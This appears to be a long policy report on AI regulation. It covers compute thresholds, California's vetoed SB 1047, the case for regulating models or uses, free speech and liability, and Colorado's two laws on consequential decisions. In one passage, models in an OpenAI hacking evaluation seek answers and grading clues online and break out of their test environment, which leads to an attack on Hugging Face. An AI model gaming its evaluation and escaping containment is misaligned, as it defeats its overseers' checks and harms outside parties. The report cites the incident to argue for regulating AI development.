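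Heim and Koessler, who wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept that training compute does not measure danger and is linked to it only indirectly. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, which tend to make misuse and accidents worse. None of these relationships is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that a regulator needs a cheap way to decide which models warrant an expensive examination, and that no other available measure does this as well.

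A developer knows how much training compute a model will use before training starts, because it has to work out how many chips it needs and for how long. It can therefore notify a regulator and secure its servers before a dangerous model exists. Cloud companies can confirm the figure from their records without seeing the developer's code or data. At any given level of technical knowledge, a developer that cuts training compute generally gets a weaker model.

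Meta's planning for its 405-billion-parameter model is good evidence that test scores can rise predictably with training compute. Meta first trained small models, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each, and used the results to choose the size of the final run. It also combined these results with data from its older models to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. The result is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, which Meta was not trying to forecast.

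Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves universities and start-ups alone. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $125 million today would cost about $16 million in a little over six years.

Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk than training compute, but developers can run them only once training is under way, small changes in their wording can alter the results, and a company could design a model to do badly on them. Another alternative, "effective compute", adjusts the compute total for better training methods, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it.

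Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to determine which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely. Apart from a few initial precautions, the safeguards required should depend on what those examinations find. They think the American order mostly followed this plan, because it required developers to report information. They also stress that most AI rules should not depend on compute. If the supermarket's ranking program discriminates against older applicants, it is harmful however little compute was used to train it.

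### The case against

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She first objects that neither the US nor the EU explained its choice of number. No research showed that something changes at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations or the US threshold of 10^26. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems appear far below either threshold.

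Hooker mainly argues that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. Developers have learned to improve models with little or no extra training compute by choosing better training data, training small models on the output of large ones, and connecting models to search engines and other tools. Hooker tracked models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that the best average score rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Much larger models fell behind them. For example, Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama model with 8 billion.

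This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. *UberWeb* gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is more than Trinity Large needed, with 400 billion parameters. Some of the small models in Hooker's comparison probably also took a great deal of computation to train.

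A comparison by compute still supports her, though less strongly. The formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the middle-sized Llama 3.1 model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is below the EU threshold, while outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above it. Yet in Meta's tests the Llama model beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on competition mathematics, by 68.0% to 64.5%, and on hard science questions, by 46.7% to 41.4%, though it did worse on one of the coding tests.

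Hooker objects that a count of training operations leaves out inference compute, which can also improve a model's performance. For example, a model can produce many answers and keep the best, or write out its reasoning before it replies. Early studies estimated that such methods improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the original training compute would. The count also doesn't reflect safety training, so two models with the same total look equally risky even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

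The order's separate threshold for biology models, 10^23 operations, shows how hard it is to choose a number. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that it or its peers were clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Heim and Koessler also doubted this threshold. Specialised biology tools typically need a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more.

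Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the dangers they care about, and examine the top 5 to 10%. EU statisticians define poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with incomes. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors released. Because the share is fixed, regulators would also examine some models even in a year when none was dangerous.

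Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of thresholds. They argued that a threshold does not have to be precise if it only triggers a closer look. They conceded that the link between compute and risk could weaken, but expected any change to be gradual.

### What reasoning models changed

That expectation was tested in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. The training greatly improved its performance in mathematics and programming, and once trained, o1 does even better on many tasks when it has longer to think.

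In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judge that inference compute and reasoning methods now contribute about as much to the abilities and risks of leading models as training compute does. Many people had expected OpenAI's next major model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. But alongside o1, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in programming and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both. The small models were very probably below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

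Reinforcement learning also changed how developers divide compute among the stages of training. They once used about 99% of it for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By July 2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages, called post-training, used 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training used so little, but that reason no longer holds.

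On balance, Hooker was right about where the gains would come from, and the change came faster than Heim and Koessler expected. This does not mean that training compute has stopped mattering. Ball and Ramakrishnan, both critics of the threshold, still expected the most powerful models of the following years to exceed whatever compute threshold legislators chose in 2025. But low training compute is now weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

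### How many models are above the thresholds

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, counts of models above a threshold depend on outside estimates. In July 2024, before adding Llama 3.1, Heim and Koessler found one model on the EU market whose developer had reported using more than 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, from an American start-up. They said GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 had probably exceeded that threshold too, and that a handful of others might have. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP.

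Two years later, Bertuzzi reported from Brussels that tens of models were about to exceed the EU threshold. The number above the American threshold of 10^26 operations is harder to check. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan did not know whether even the full-sized o1 and o3 had crossed it. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Llama 3.1, they are now near 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, but this is only an extrapolation. Biden's order would have given the American government the actual figures.

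### Too much and too little at once

Some critics complain that a compute threshold covers too many models and others that it covers too few, and both can be right. In the same month, one developer might release a large model trained to translate between a hundred languages, which takes a lot of computation because each language needs its share of the model's capacity. Another might release a small model trained intensively on programming problems that is very good at finding security holes. A threshold between the two would cover the translation model and miss the programming model. Lowering it to include the programming model would bring in many more harmless models, and raising it to exclude the translation model would let more dangerous ones through. No compute threshold can separate dangerous models from harmless ones if some of the harmless models took more compute to train.

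Both errors get worse over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they let companies nowhere near the frontier reach it. Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise it, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which could make a once dangerous ability less of a threat.

Using a compute threshold as a first filter deals well with only one of the two possible errors. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold files some reports, examines the model and shows that it poses little risk, but a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't trigger an examination. A law can limit this damage by letting the regulator add individual models, as the EU's does. The American order's reporting provisions gave the Commerce Department no such power, and it could only change the technical conditions for everyone.

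### What counts as training

A legal threshold also needs a definition of training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is becoming harder to write. They raise several questions:

- **Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Should the compute spent on writing it count?
- **Failed runs.** Training often breaks off and restarts from a saved copy. Should the repeated work count twice? Should a technique that was tried and brought no improvement count at all?
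- **Continual learning.** If future models go on learning while people use them, does all that use count as training? Then almost any popular model would eventually cross the threshold.
- **Automated research.** If a model above the threshold invents a better design, and its developer uses the design to train a model below the threshold, should the second model be covered because of the first?

Some of these situations are already common. In the period for which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists causes, faulty chips alone interrupted Meta's training 148 times. Meta also used its largest model to improve the smaller ones, so some of the 70-billion-parameter model's abilities depend on computation that the formula counts only toward the largest model.

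Official definitions differ on which compute counts toward a threshold. The recitals of the EU's AI Act count all compute meant to improve a model before its release, including for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The US Commerce Department's draft rule counted compute used in any process by which a model learns from data, but did not mention the compute used to generate that data. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning because a model's developer and other companies repeat it so often that constantly recalculating the total would be a burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they expect American states to answer them differently, so one model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

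If post-training is a fifth of total training compute, leaving it out lowers the count by 20%, which is about two months' growth when compute grows fourfold a year. Few developers would escape a law or come under one for long because of that difference. The choice between active and total parameters matters far more because it changes the result thirtyfold for Trinity Large. Continual learning could remove any upper limit on the count.

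### Proposals on inference

Even if ability now depends partly on inference compute, a legal threshold for it would be difficult to set, because the user or the company running the model decides how much to use for each question. A yearly total would mostly identify popular products, since millions of people asking for recipes would use more computation than one person spending a week on a cyberattack.

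Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU and American thresholds both attach duties to training and do not address inference. The order's reporting requirement for large computing clusters was a partial exception, because those clusters could also run models for customers, but the order measured them by their capacity for training.

Instead of proposing a new threshold, Ansari sorts twenty methods of supervision into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One verification method is to check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. This doesn't mean the methods are ready for a regulator to use, and the ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed on five.

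The obvious place to apply such methods is at the cloud companies and AI providers that run models for others. These companies know who has rented thousands of chips for months to train a model, but inference reaches them as an enormous number of small requests, many sent by software. Checking those requests means looking at what users are doing, so privacy law is a much bigger obstacle than it is for training runs. Supervision through providers also misses people who run downloaded models on their own machines. Even at the providers, Ansari found no method adequate against a state with advanced technical abilities that runs the model itself.

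## California's vetoed bill and the dispute over regulating models or uses

In 2024 California nearly wrote the threshold from Biden's order into a statute. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. The State Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the State Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature passed the bill in less than seven months, compared with 38 for the EU's AI Act, so slow lawmaking did not defeat it. Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models rather than what people do with them.

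### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

The bill's $100 million condition would soon have mattered more than its compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million, and at the rate of price decline they cite, that falls below $100 million in about eight months. From 2027 a state agency was to revise the compute threshold every year, but it had no power to lower the $100 million condition, which would only rise with inflation. The agency could therefore never have extended the bill to a dangerous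 model that a developer had trained from scratch for less than that amount.

The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

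Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. It also required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

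"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court applying it would have compared the developer's safety plan with those of other companies with similarly powerful models. As industry practice improved, the legal duty would have become stricter without an amendment.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have created a new state office to oversee developers. Late amendments gave enforcement to the attorney general and allowed civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $15 million for a model trained with $150 million of compute. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to stop a release. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according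 to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He also thought a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did not act, but he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

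His best-known complaint was that the bill ignored whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", helps to make critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that it instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

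The complaint about deployment does not fit the harms in the bill. High-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data are good signs of danger in systems that judge people, such as the supermarket's ranking software, but they would not identify someone planning a biological attack at home with an ordinary chatbot. The same model may also suggest recipes and help the attacker, so a developer cannot make only the dangerous function safe.

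Newsom's argument about small models was stronger, since the $100 million condition would have exempted them regardless of their capabilities. But it supports a better test of which models are dangerous, not a law about uses. On the question of pace, he did not mention the bill's yearly revision of the compute threshold or its flexible standard of care. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

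### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, had urged Newsom to veto the bill in an article for TIME. Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the general-purpose technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes the same argument by comparing AI to hammers, since the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but has no special rules for making hammers.

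Under SB 1047, however, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been liable for a criminal's misuse of its model. The comparison with motors is also weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can see customers' requests and refuse them, which no motor manufacturer can do. Once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it is in much the same position as the manufacturer.

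Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, give a better argument from their own work at New York University. They built DBOT, a group of AI agents that imitates the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran values shares. Unlike Damodaran, DBOT gives varying answers when asked repeatedly about the same company. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average. Dhar and Sedoc accept that much variation, but would trust the system much less if the figure were 30%. An architect who wants ideas for a house might welcome far more variation. So no single limit on a model's variability would suit both uses, and a regulator has to know the use before deciding what counts as a defect. For financial applications, they suggest disclosing the expected variation, and for AI companions, checking users' ages and detecting signs of crisis.

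Use-based rules can also last a long time. An article in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the 1996 American health privacy law, which protects patient data in AI tools that did not exist when Congress passed it. The article assumes that law will always lag behind technology and concludes that legislators should regulate results rather than tools.

Another argument for regulating uses is that models cross borders more easily than laws do. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model whose weights anyone could download, modify and run. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites the release in arguing that AI policy regulates the wrong thing. A California requirement to test models before release would have been hard to enforce against Moonshot, but a law on hiring or medical advice still applies to a Californian company that uses Kimi K3.

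According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's summary of the debate, advocates of use-based rules also want developers to be free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. Ng worried most about open models, which let outside researchers find flaws and small companies compete. SB 1047's cost thresholds would have exempted a start-up that spent a few million dollars adapting another developer's model. But the bill could still have hurt the start-up indirectly, because the original developer would have had to consider what others might do with the weights and might have decided not to publish them.

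### Publishing models and the First Amendment

A law that limits the publication of models may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The main precedent dates from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court held that the source code was speech and that the export restriction was unconstitutional, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Critics of SB 1047 argued that model weights, or a model's answers, deserve the same protection.

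A group of legal scholars who disagreed about the bill's merits agreed that this objection was weak. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, their paper on an earlier draft, points out that no person writes model weights or can read them, whereas programmers write source code partly for other people to read. A model's answers also don't express what its developer thinks. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, for example, but OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them. The scholars therefore expected courts to apply at most "intermediate scrutiny", which allows a restriction that serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than that purpose requires.

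Others think the risk is greater. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would subject restrictions on them to the strictest test. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but that restricting the release of open models would still be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before publication, which courts view with particular suspicion. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include safeguards for speech in case weights are protected. SB 1047 was less exposed to a First Amendment challenge than a licensing system would have been, because developers did not need official permission to publish.

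Laws that regulate uses of AI also face free-speech challenges. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that federal courts have blocked laws against election deepfakes in Hawaii and California because the laws might deter parody and satire. In 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudifier" apps. Mike Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, despises these apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The law makes companies strictly liable, which means they can be liable even if they were not at fault. In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects the appeal to help decide whether the Constitution allows that. A state that wants to avoid speech litigation therefore gains little by regulating uses instead of models, and would do better to write a narrow law.

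### What a rule on uses misses

If a developer introduces a flaw during training, the company using the model may have no way to find it. Dhar and Sedoc favour regulating uses, but they give an example of this problem. They found that a new OpenAI model, which was supposed to flatter users less, had also become more pessimistic in its assessments of financial markets, which they assume nobody intended. The two professors noticed the change after years of work on DBOT, but a small investment firm might not have. A law can still make the firm responsible for bad advice, but only the developer can retrain the model to correct the cause.

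Some dangers arise before a model is available outside its developer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test in which OpenAI evaluated models on a set of hacking problems, according to MacCarthy and Beier (2026) in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. Instead of solving the problems directly, the models looked online for the answers and for clues to how OpenAI was grading them. The testing environment should have kept them off the internet, but OpenAI's researchers did not monitor them and gave them as much time and computation as they needed to break out. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must also cover research and testing. Use-based rules could cover testing if it counted as a use, but such a rule would apply almost entirely to developers and their unreleased models, so in practice it would regulate model development.

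In an *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. Under use-based rules, a regulator that discovers a harmful product can normally order the company to withdraw it, but no company can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already copied. Kimi K3 is therefore evidence for both sides, because one state's rules on models can do little about a foreign release, and rules on uses come too late for anyone who ignores them.

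The letter's signatories also ask what the "application" is when a criminal uses a general model to do enormous damage. A legislature can list uses such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, but it cannot make a complete list for a system that carries out whatever task a user types in, and using it to commit crimes is already illegal. Supporters of use-based rules have a similar argument against testing models. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that regulators would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist at the time of the test, and recommends continuous checks in the real world instead. Unforeseen uses limit both approaches, but they limit model testing less. A test for help with bioweapons can reveal that a model is dangerous even if nobody can predict who will ask for that help or through which product, while a list of regulated uses provides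 no such general warning.

Use-based rules can also affect far more businesses than rules on models. Dean Ball, in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, highlights the claim that regulating by "use" or "risk" sounds friendlier to the market but often has a much broader scope. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers, whereas Colorado's legislators found that a rule on consequential decisions applies to shops, banks and landlords.

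Rules on uses are still needed alongside rules on models. Toner and Fist, who led workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, warned that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, so a law limited to those systems would neglect these harms. Curl and Rozenshtein advise legislators to identify the harm first and then the actor best placed to prevent it. For a biased hiring program, that actor may be the software seller or the employer, but for a model that can design a pathogen, it is almost certainly the developer.

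### Existing law and liability after the harm

Some critics of SB 1047 would have no AI-specific rules for either models or uses, and would rely instead on laws that forbid harmful results regardless of how people cause them. Chisholm (2026) makes this case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. Fraud is illegal with or without AI. Civil rights and fair lending laws apply to algorithms, and antitrust law forbids competitors from using software to fix prices. None of these laws requires a definition of AI, and neither does the common law that Dickinson and Frazier prefer.

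The Air Canada case shows how well this can work. The airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline negligent, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The customer knew about the false promise, could identify the company, and claimed an amount the company could easily pay. Existing law works less well when one of these conditions is missing. The rejected applicant in the supermarket's case, for example, may never learn that she has a claim.

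A simple calculation shows where liability stops giving companies enough reason to be careful. Suppose that releasing a model has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*. The developer has assets worth *A*, and if the harm occurs, victims have a chance *q* of proving that the developer is responsible. A precaution that removes the risk is worth its price to society if it costs less than *p* × *H*. A developer that considers only its own legal costs will pay for the precaution only if it costs less than

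*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it has.

For an airline refund, *H* is tiny compared with *A*, and *q* is close to 1, so the two amounts are nearly equal. But suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and victims would have an even chance of proving its responsibility. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected legal bill is only $1 million. A $5 million safeguard that eliminated the risk would be well worth it for society, but would cost the company more than it saved in expected damages. Higher damages can make up for a low *q*, but not once the developer has run out of assets. These numbers are illustrative, and developers also care about their reputations and, presumably, about not causing catastrophes.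 The largest ones also have much more than $2 billion to lose, so the gap is widest for small companies with powerful models.

Chisholm's best argument for the courts is that thousands of judges learn from real disputes instead of guessing about future ones. That is a good reason to rely on them for refunds and loans, where mistakes are common and do limited damage. Judges cannot learn about catastrophes this way, because the first case may come after many people have died. Chisholm allows for rules made before anyone is hurt, provided lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to it. SB 1047 came close to meeting that test. It specified the harms it covered, and several provisions addressed known weaknesses of liability. Developers would have had to try to make harm traceable to their models, which would have raised *q*. Courts could have held affiliated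 companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to escape liability, which would have raised *A*. The attorney general could also have acted before any harm occurred.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to relying on old laws for a different reason. They argue that a government accumulates "regulatory debt" when it applies laws written for other industries to AI, much as programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline make every later change to the software harder. They want Congress to establish a new expert agency instead. Their criticism is fair when a law is stretched beyond its purpose, but less so for laws against fraud or discrimination, which apply across industries.

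### One cyberattack under four kinds of rule

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a California power company's network and shut it down. The blackout causes $700 million of damage, enough to count as a critical harm under SB 1047.

| Kind of rule | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based | A rule on AI in critical infrastructure applies to the power company, if it runs its grid with AI. The gang ignores all such rules. | Prosecutors can charge the gang with hacking, if they can find its members. |
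| Outcome-based | The risk of lawsuits gives the developer some reason to add safeguards. | The power company can sue the developer, but has to prove that it was careless and that the model made the difference. |
| Model-based, as in SB 1047 | The developer must assess whether the model can help with such an attack, and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable. | The attorney general can sue for damages and a penalty if the developer broke its duties. |
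| Entity-based | The developer must explain how it limits hacking with all its models, including cheap ones. | The regulator can check whether the developer did what it had promised. |

Whether regulation could have prevented the attack depends largely on how the gang got the model. If it rented access, the company running the model could have noticed the requests and closed the account, and a use-based rule could require every such company to watch for hacking. If the gang downloaded the weights, it could remove the safeguards and work unobserved. Controlling the model could then have prevented the attack only before the weights were published, and only the rules on models and on developers address that decision in advance. But SB 1047 would not have applied if training had cost $60 million. And if the developer was a foreign company like Moonshot, California could have done little except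 require the power company to secure its network against intruders, whatever tools they use.

The results are different if there is no gang and the attack comes from a developer's own test, as it did at Hugging Face. Liability becomes much more useful, because the victim can identify a wealthy defendant, whose own records may show what happened. A rule limited to deployed systems would not cover the test. The EU's reporting duty also fits badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that, of the Act's four kinds of serious incident, only serious harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general if the model was above the bill's thresholds and its escape had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That duty did not depend on the model being released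 or the damage being completed.

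## Colorado's law on consequential decisions, repealed before it took effect

In the spring of 2024, Colorado passed a law on uses of AI while California's legislators were debating a bill on AI models. According to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legislators introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on 10 April and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, then replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply with it. The replacement, SB 26-189, is much lighter and applies from 1 January 2027.

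Neither law has a compute threshold or depends on a particular AI technique. If rules on uses last longer than rules on models, the first law should have been slow to become outdated.

### What the first law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "consequential decisions", those with a material effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the result, so a score that a recruiter merely consulted could qualify.

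The law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. Developers would also have had to give deployers documents describing the training data, the system's limits and how the developers had tested it for discrimination.

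The law gave deployers most of the continuing duties. It required each to have a risk management programme naming the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination. Each also had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and known limitations, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. If a deployer discovered that its system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

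In return, courts would presume that a company that followed these procedures had used reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data.

The EU's high-risk duties were held up because they depended on standards that nobody had written yet. Colorado's law avoided this problem by referring companies to an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and to the "latest version" of a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Colorado's benchmark would have changed whenever the agency revised that framework.

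### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers nearly the same decisions but leaves out legal services. It drops the term "high-risk" and applies to "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, for decisions about individuals.

| Duty | SB 24-205, repealed | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
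|---|---|---|
| Care | Developers and deployers take reasonable care against discrimination | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers with 50 or more employees | None |
| Reports of discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Normally given directly to the person, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
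| Explanation of a refusal | The main reasons, the system's part in them, and the type and source of the data | A description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, with instructions for requesting more |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
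| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

Only the attorney general can enforce either law. Under the new law, a company that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general may sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That provision expires in 2030.

SB 26-189 also has a narrower trigger. SB 24-205 would have covered a score that was capable of changing the decision, while the new law requires the score to be more than a minimal factor and to actually affect the outcome. A company can therefore argue afterwards that it would have rejected the applicant anyway.

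The new law goes further than the repealed one in a few respects. It protects people from other states who apply for something in Colorado, and it has no exemption for small deployers, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. The repealed law already exempted a qualifying firm with 20 employees from the risk programme and the assessments, so the repeal removed fewer duties for small employers than for large ones.

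Technical change could cause more trouble for the new law than for the old one. Suppose a landlord pastes twenty rental applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. SB 24-205 would have covered the landlord, because its exemption for chatbots with a suitable use policy didn't apply when the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. SB 26-189 exempts a chatbot if its terms prohibit using it for such decisions and no "person" marketed, configured or intended it for them. The landlord's own intention probably rules out the exemption, but a lawyer could argue that only the developer's intention matters.

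### One rejected applicant under each law

Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier example has a branch in Denver. Its software scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the chain interviews those above 60. The 58-year-old applicant gets 52 because the software misread her CV and recorded a nine-year gap in her employment, and because it marks down people whose first job began before 1995. Nobody at the chain knows that it marks people down for this.

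SB 24-205 would have required the chain to send the applicant a notice with a plain description of the software before scoring her. Under SB 26-189, a link on the application page is enough.

SB 24-205 would have entitled her to the main reasons for the rejection, which might have revealed the false gap at once. Under SB 26-189, the chain must tell her within 30 days that the software scored her and what part the score played. If she asks, it must also give her the software's name, version and developer, and the categories and sources of data it used, as far as the developer has supplied these details. She then has to request her own data, notice the gap and ask for a correction. The attorney general's rules may require a fuller explanation, since Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft set detailed standards for these disclosures.

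The two laws are harder to compare on human review. SB 24-205 required it if technically feasible, which it nearly always is for a job application. Under SB 26-189, an employer could argue that reconsidering thousands of rejections is not commercially reasonable. But when a review does happen, the new law demands more of the reviewer, who must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, and look at primary evidence such as the applicant's CV without defaulting to the score. SB 24-205 did not define "human review".

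Neither correcting her data nor reviewing her case is likely to expose the penalty for early careers. The date of her first job is accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and a reviewer who sees only her file cannot detect a pattern across thousands of files. SB 24-205 would have made the companies look for such patterns. The seller would have had to document its tests for discrimination before supplying the software, and the chain would have had to check the system every year.

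SB 26-189 doesn't require any company to check whether the software discriminates. The applicant can still sue for age discrimination, and the new law helps a little by dividing fault between the chain and the seller. It also voids contracts in which one of them agrees to pay for the other's discrimination. But she would need evidence, and although the chain must keep records of its notices and software versions, it doesn't have to calculate how often the software rejects older people.

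The first law might not have exposed the pattern either, because a careless employer could have completed the required assessment without finding it. The law prescribed no statistical test, required deployers to include only what they could reasonably know, and kept assessments sent to the attorney general out of public records.

### Why use-based rules reach so many businesses

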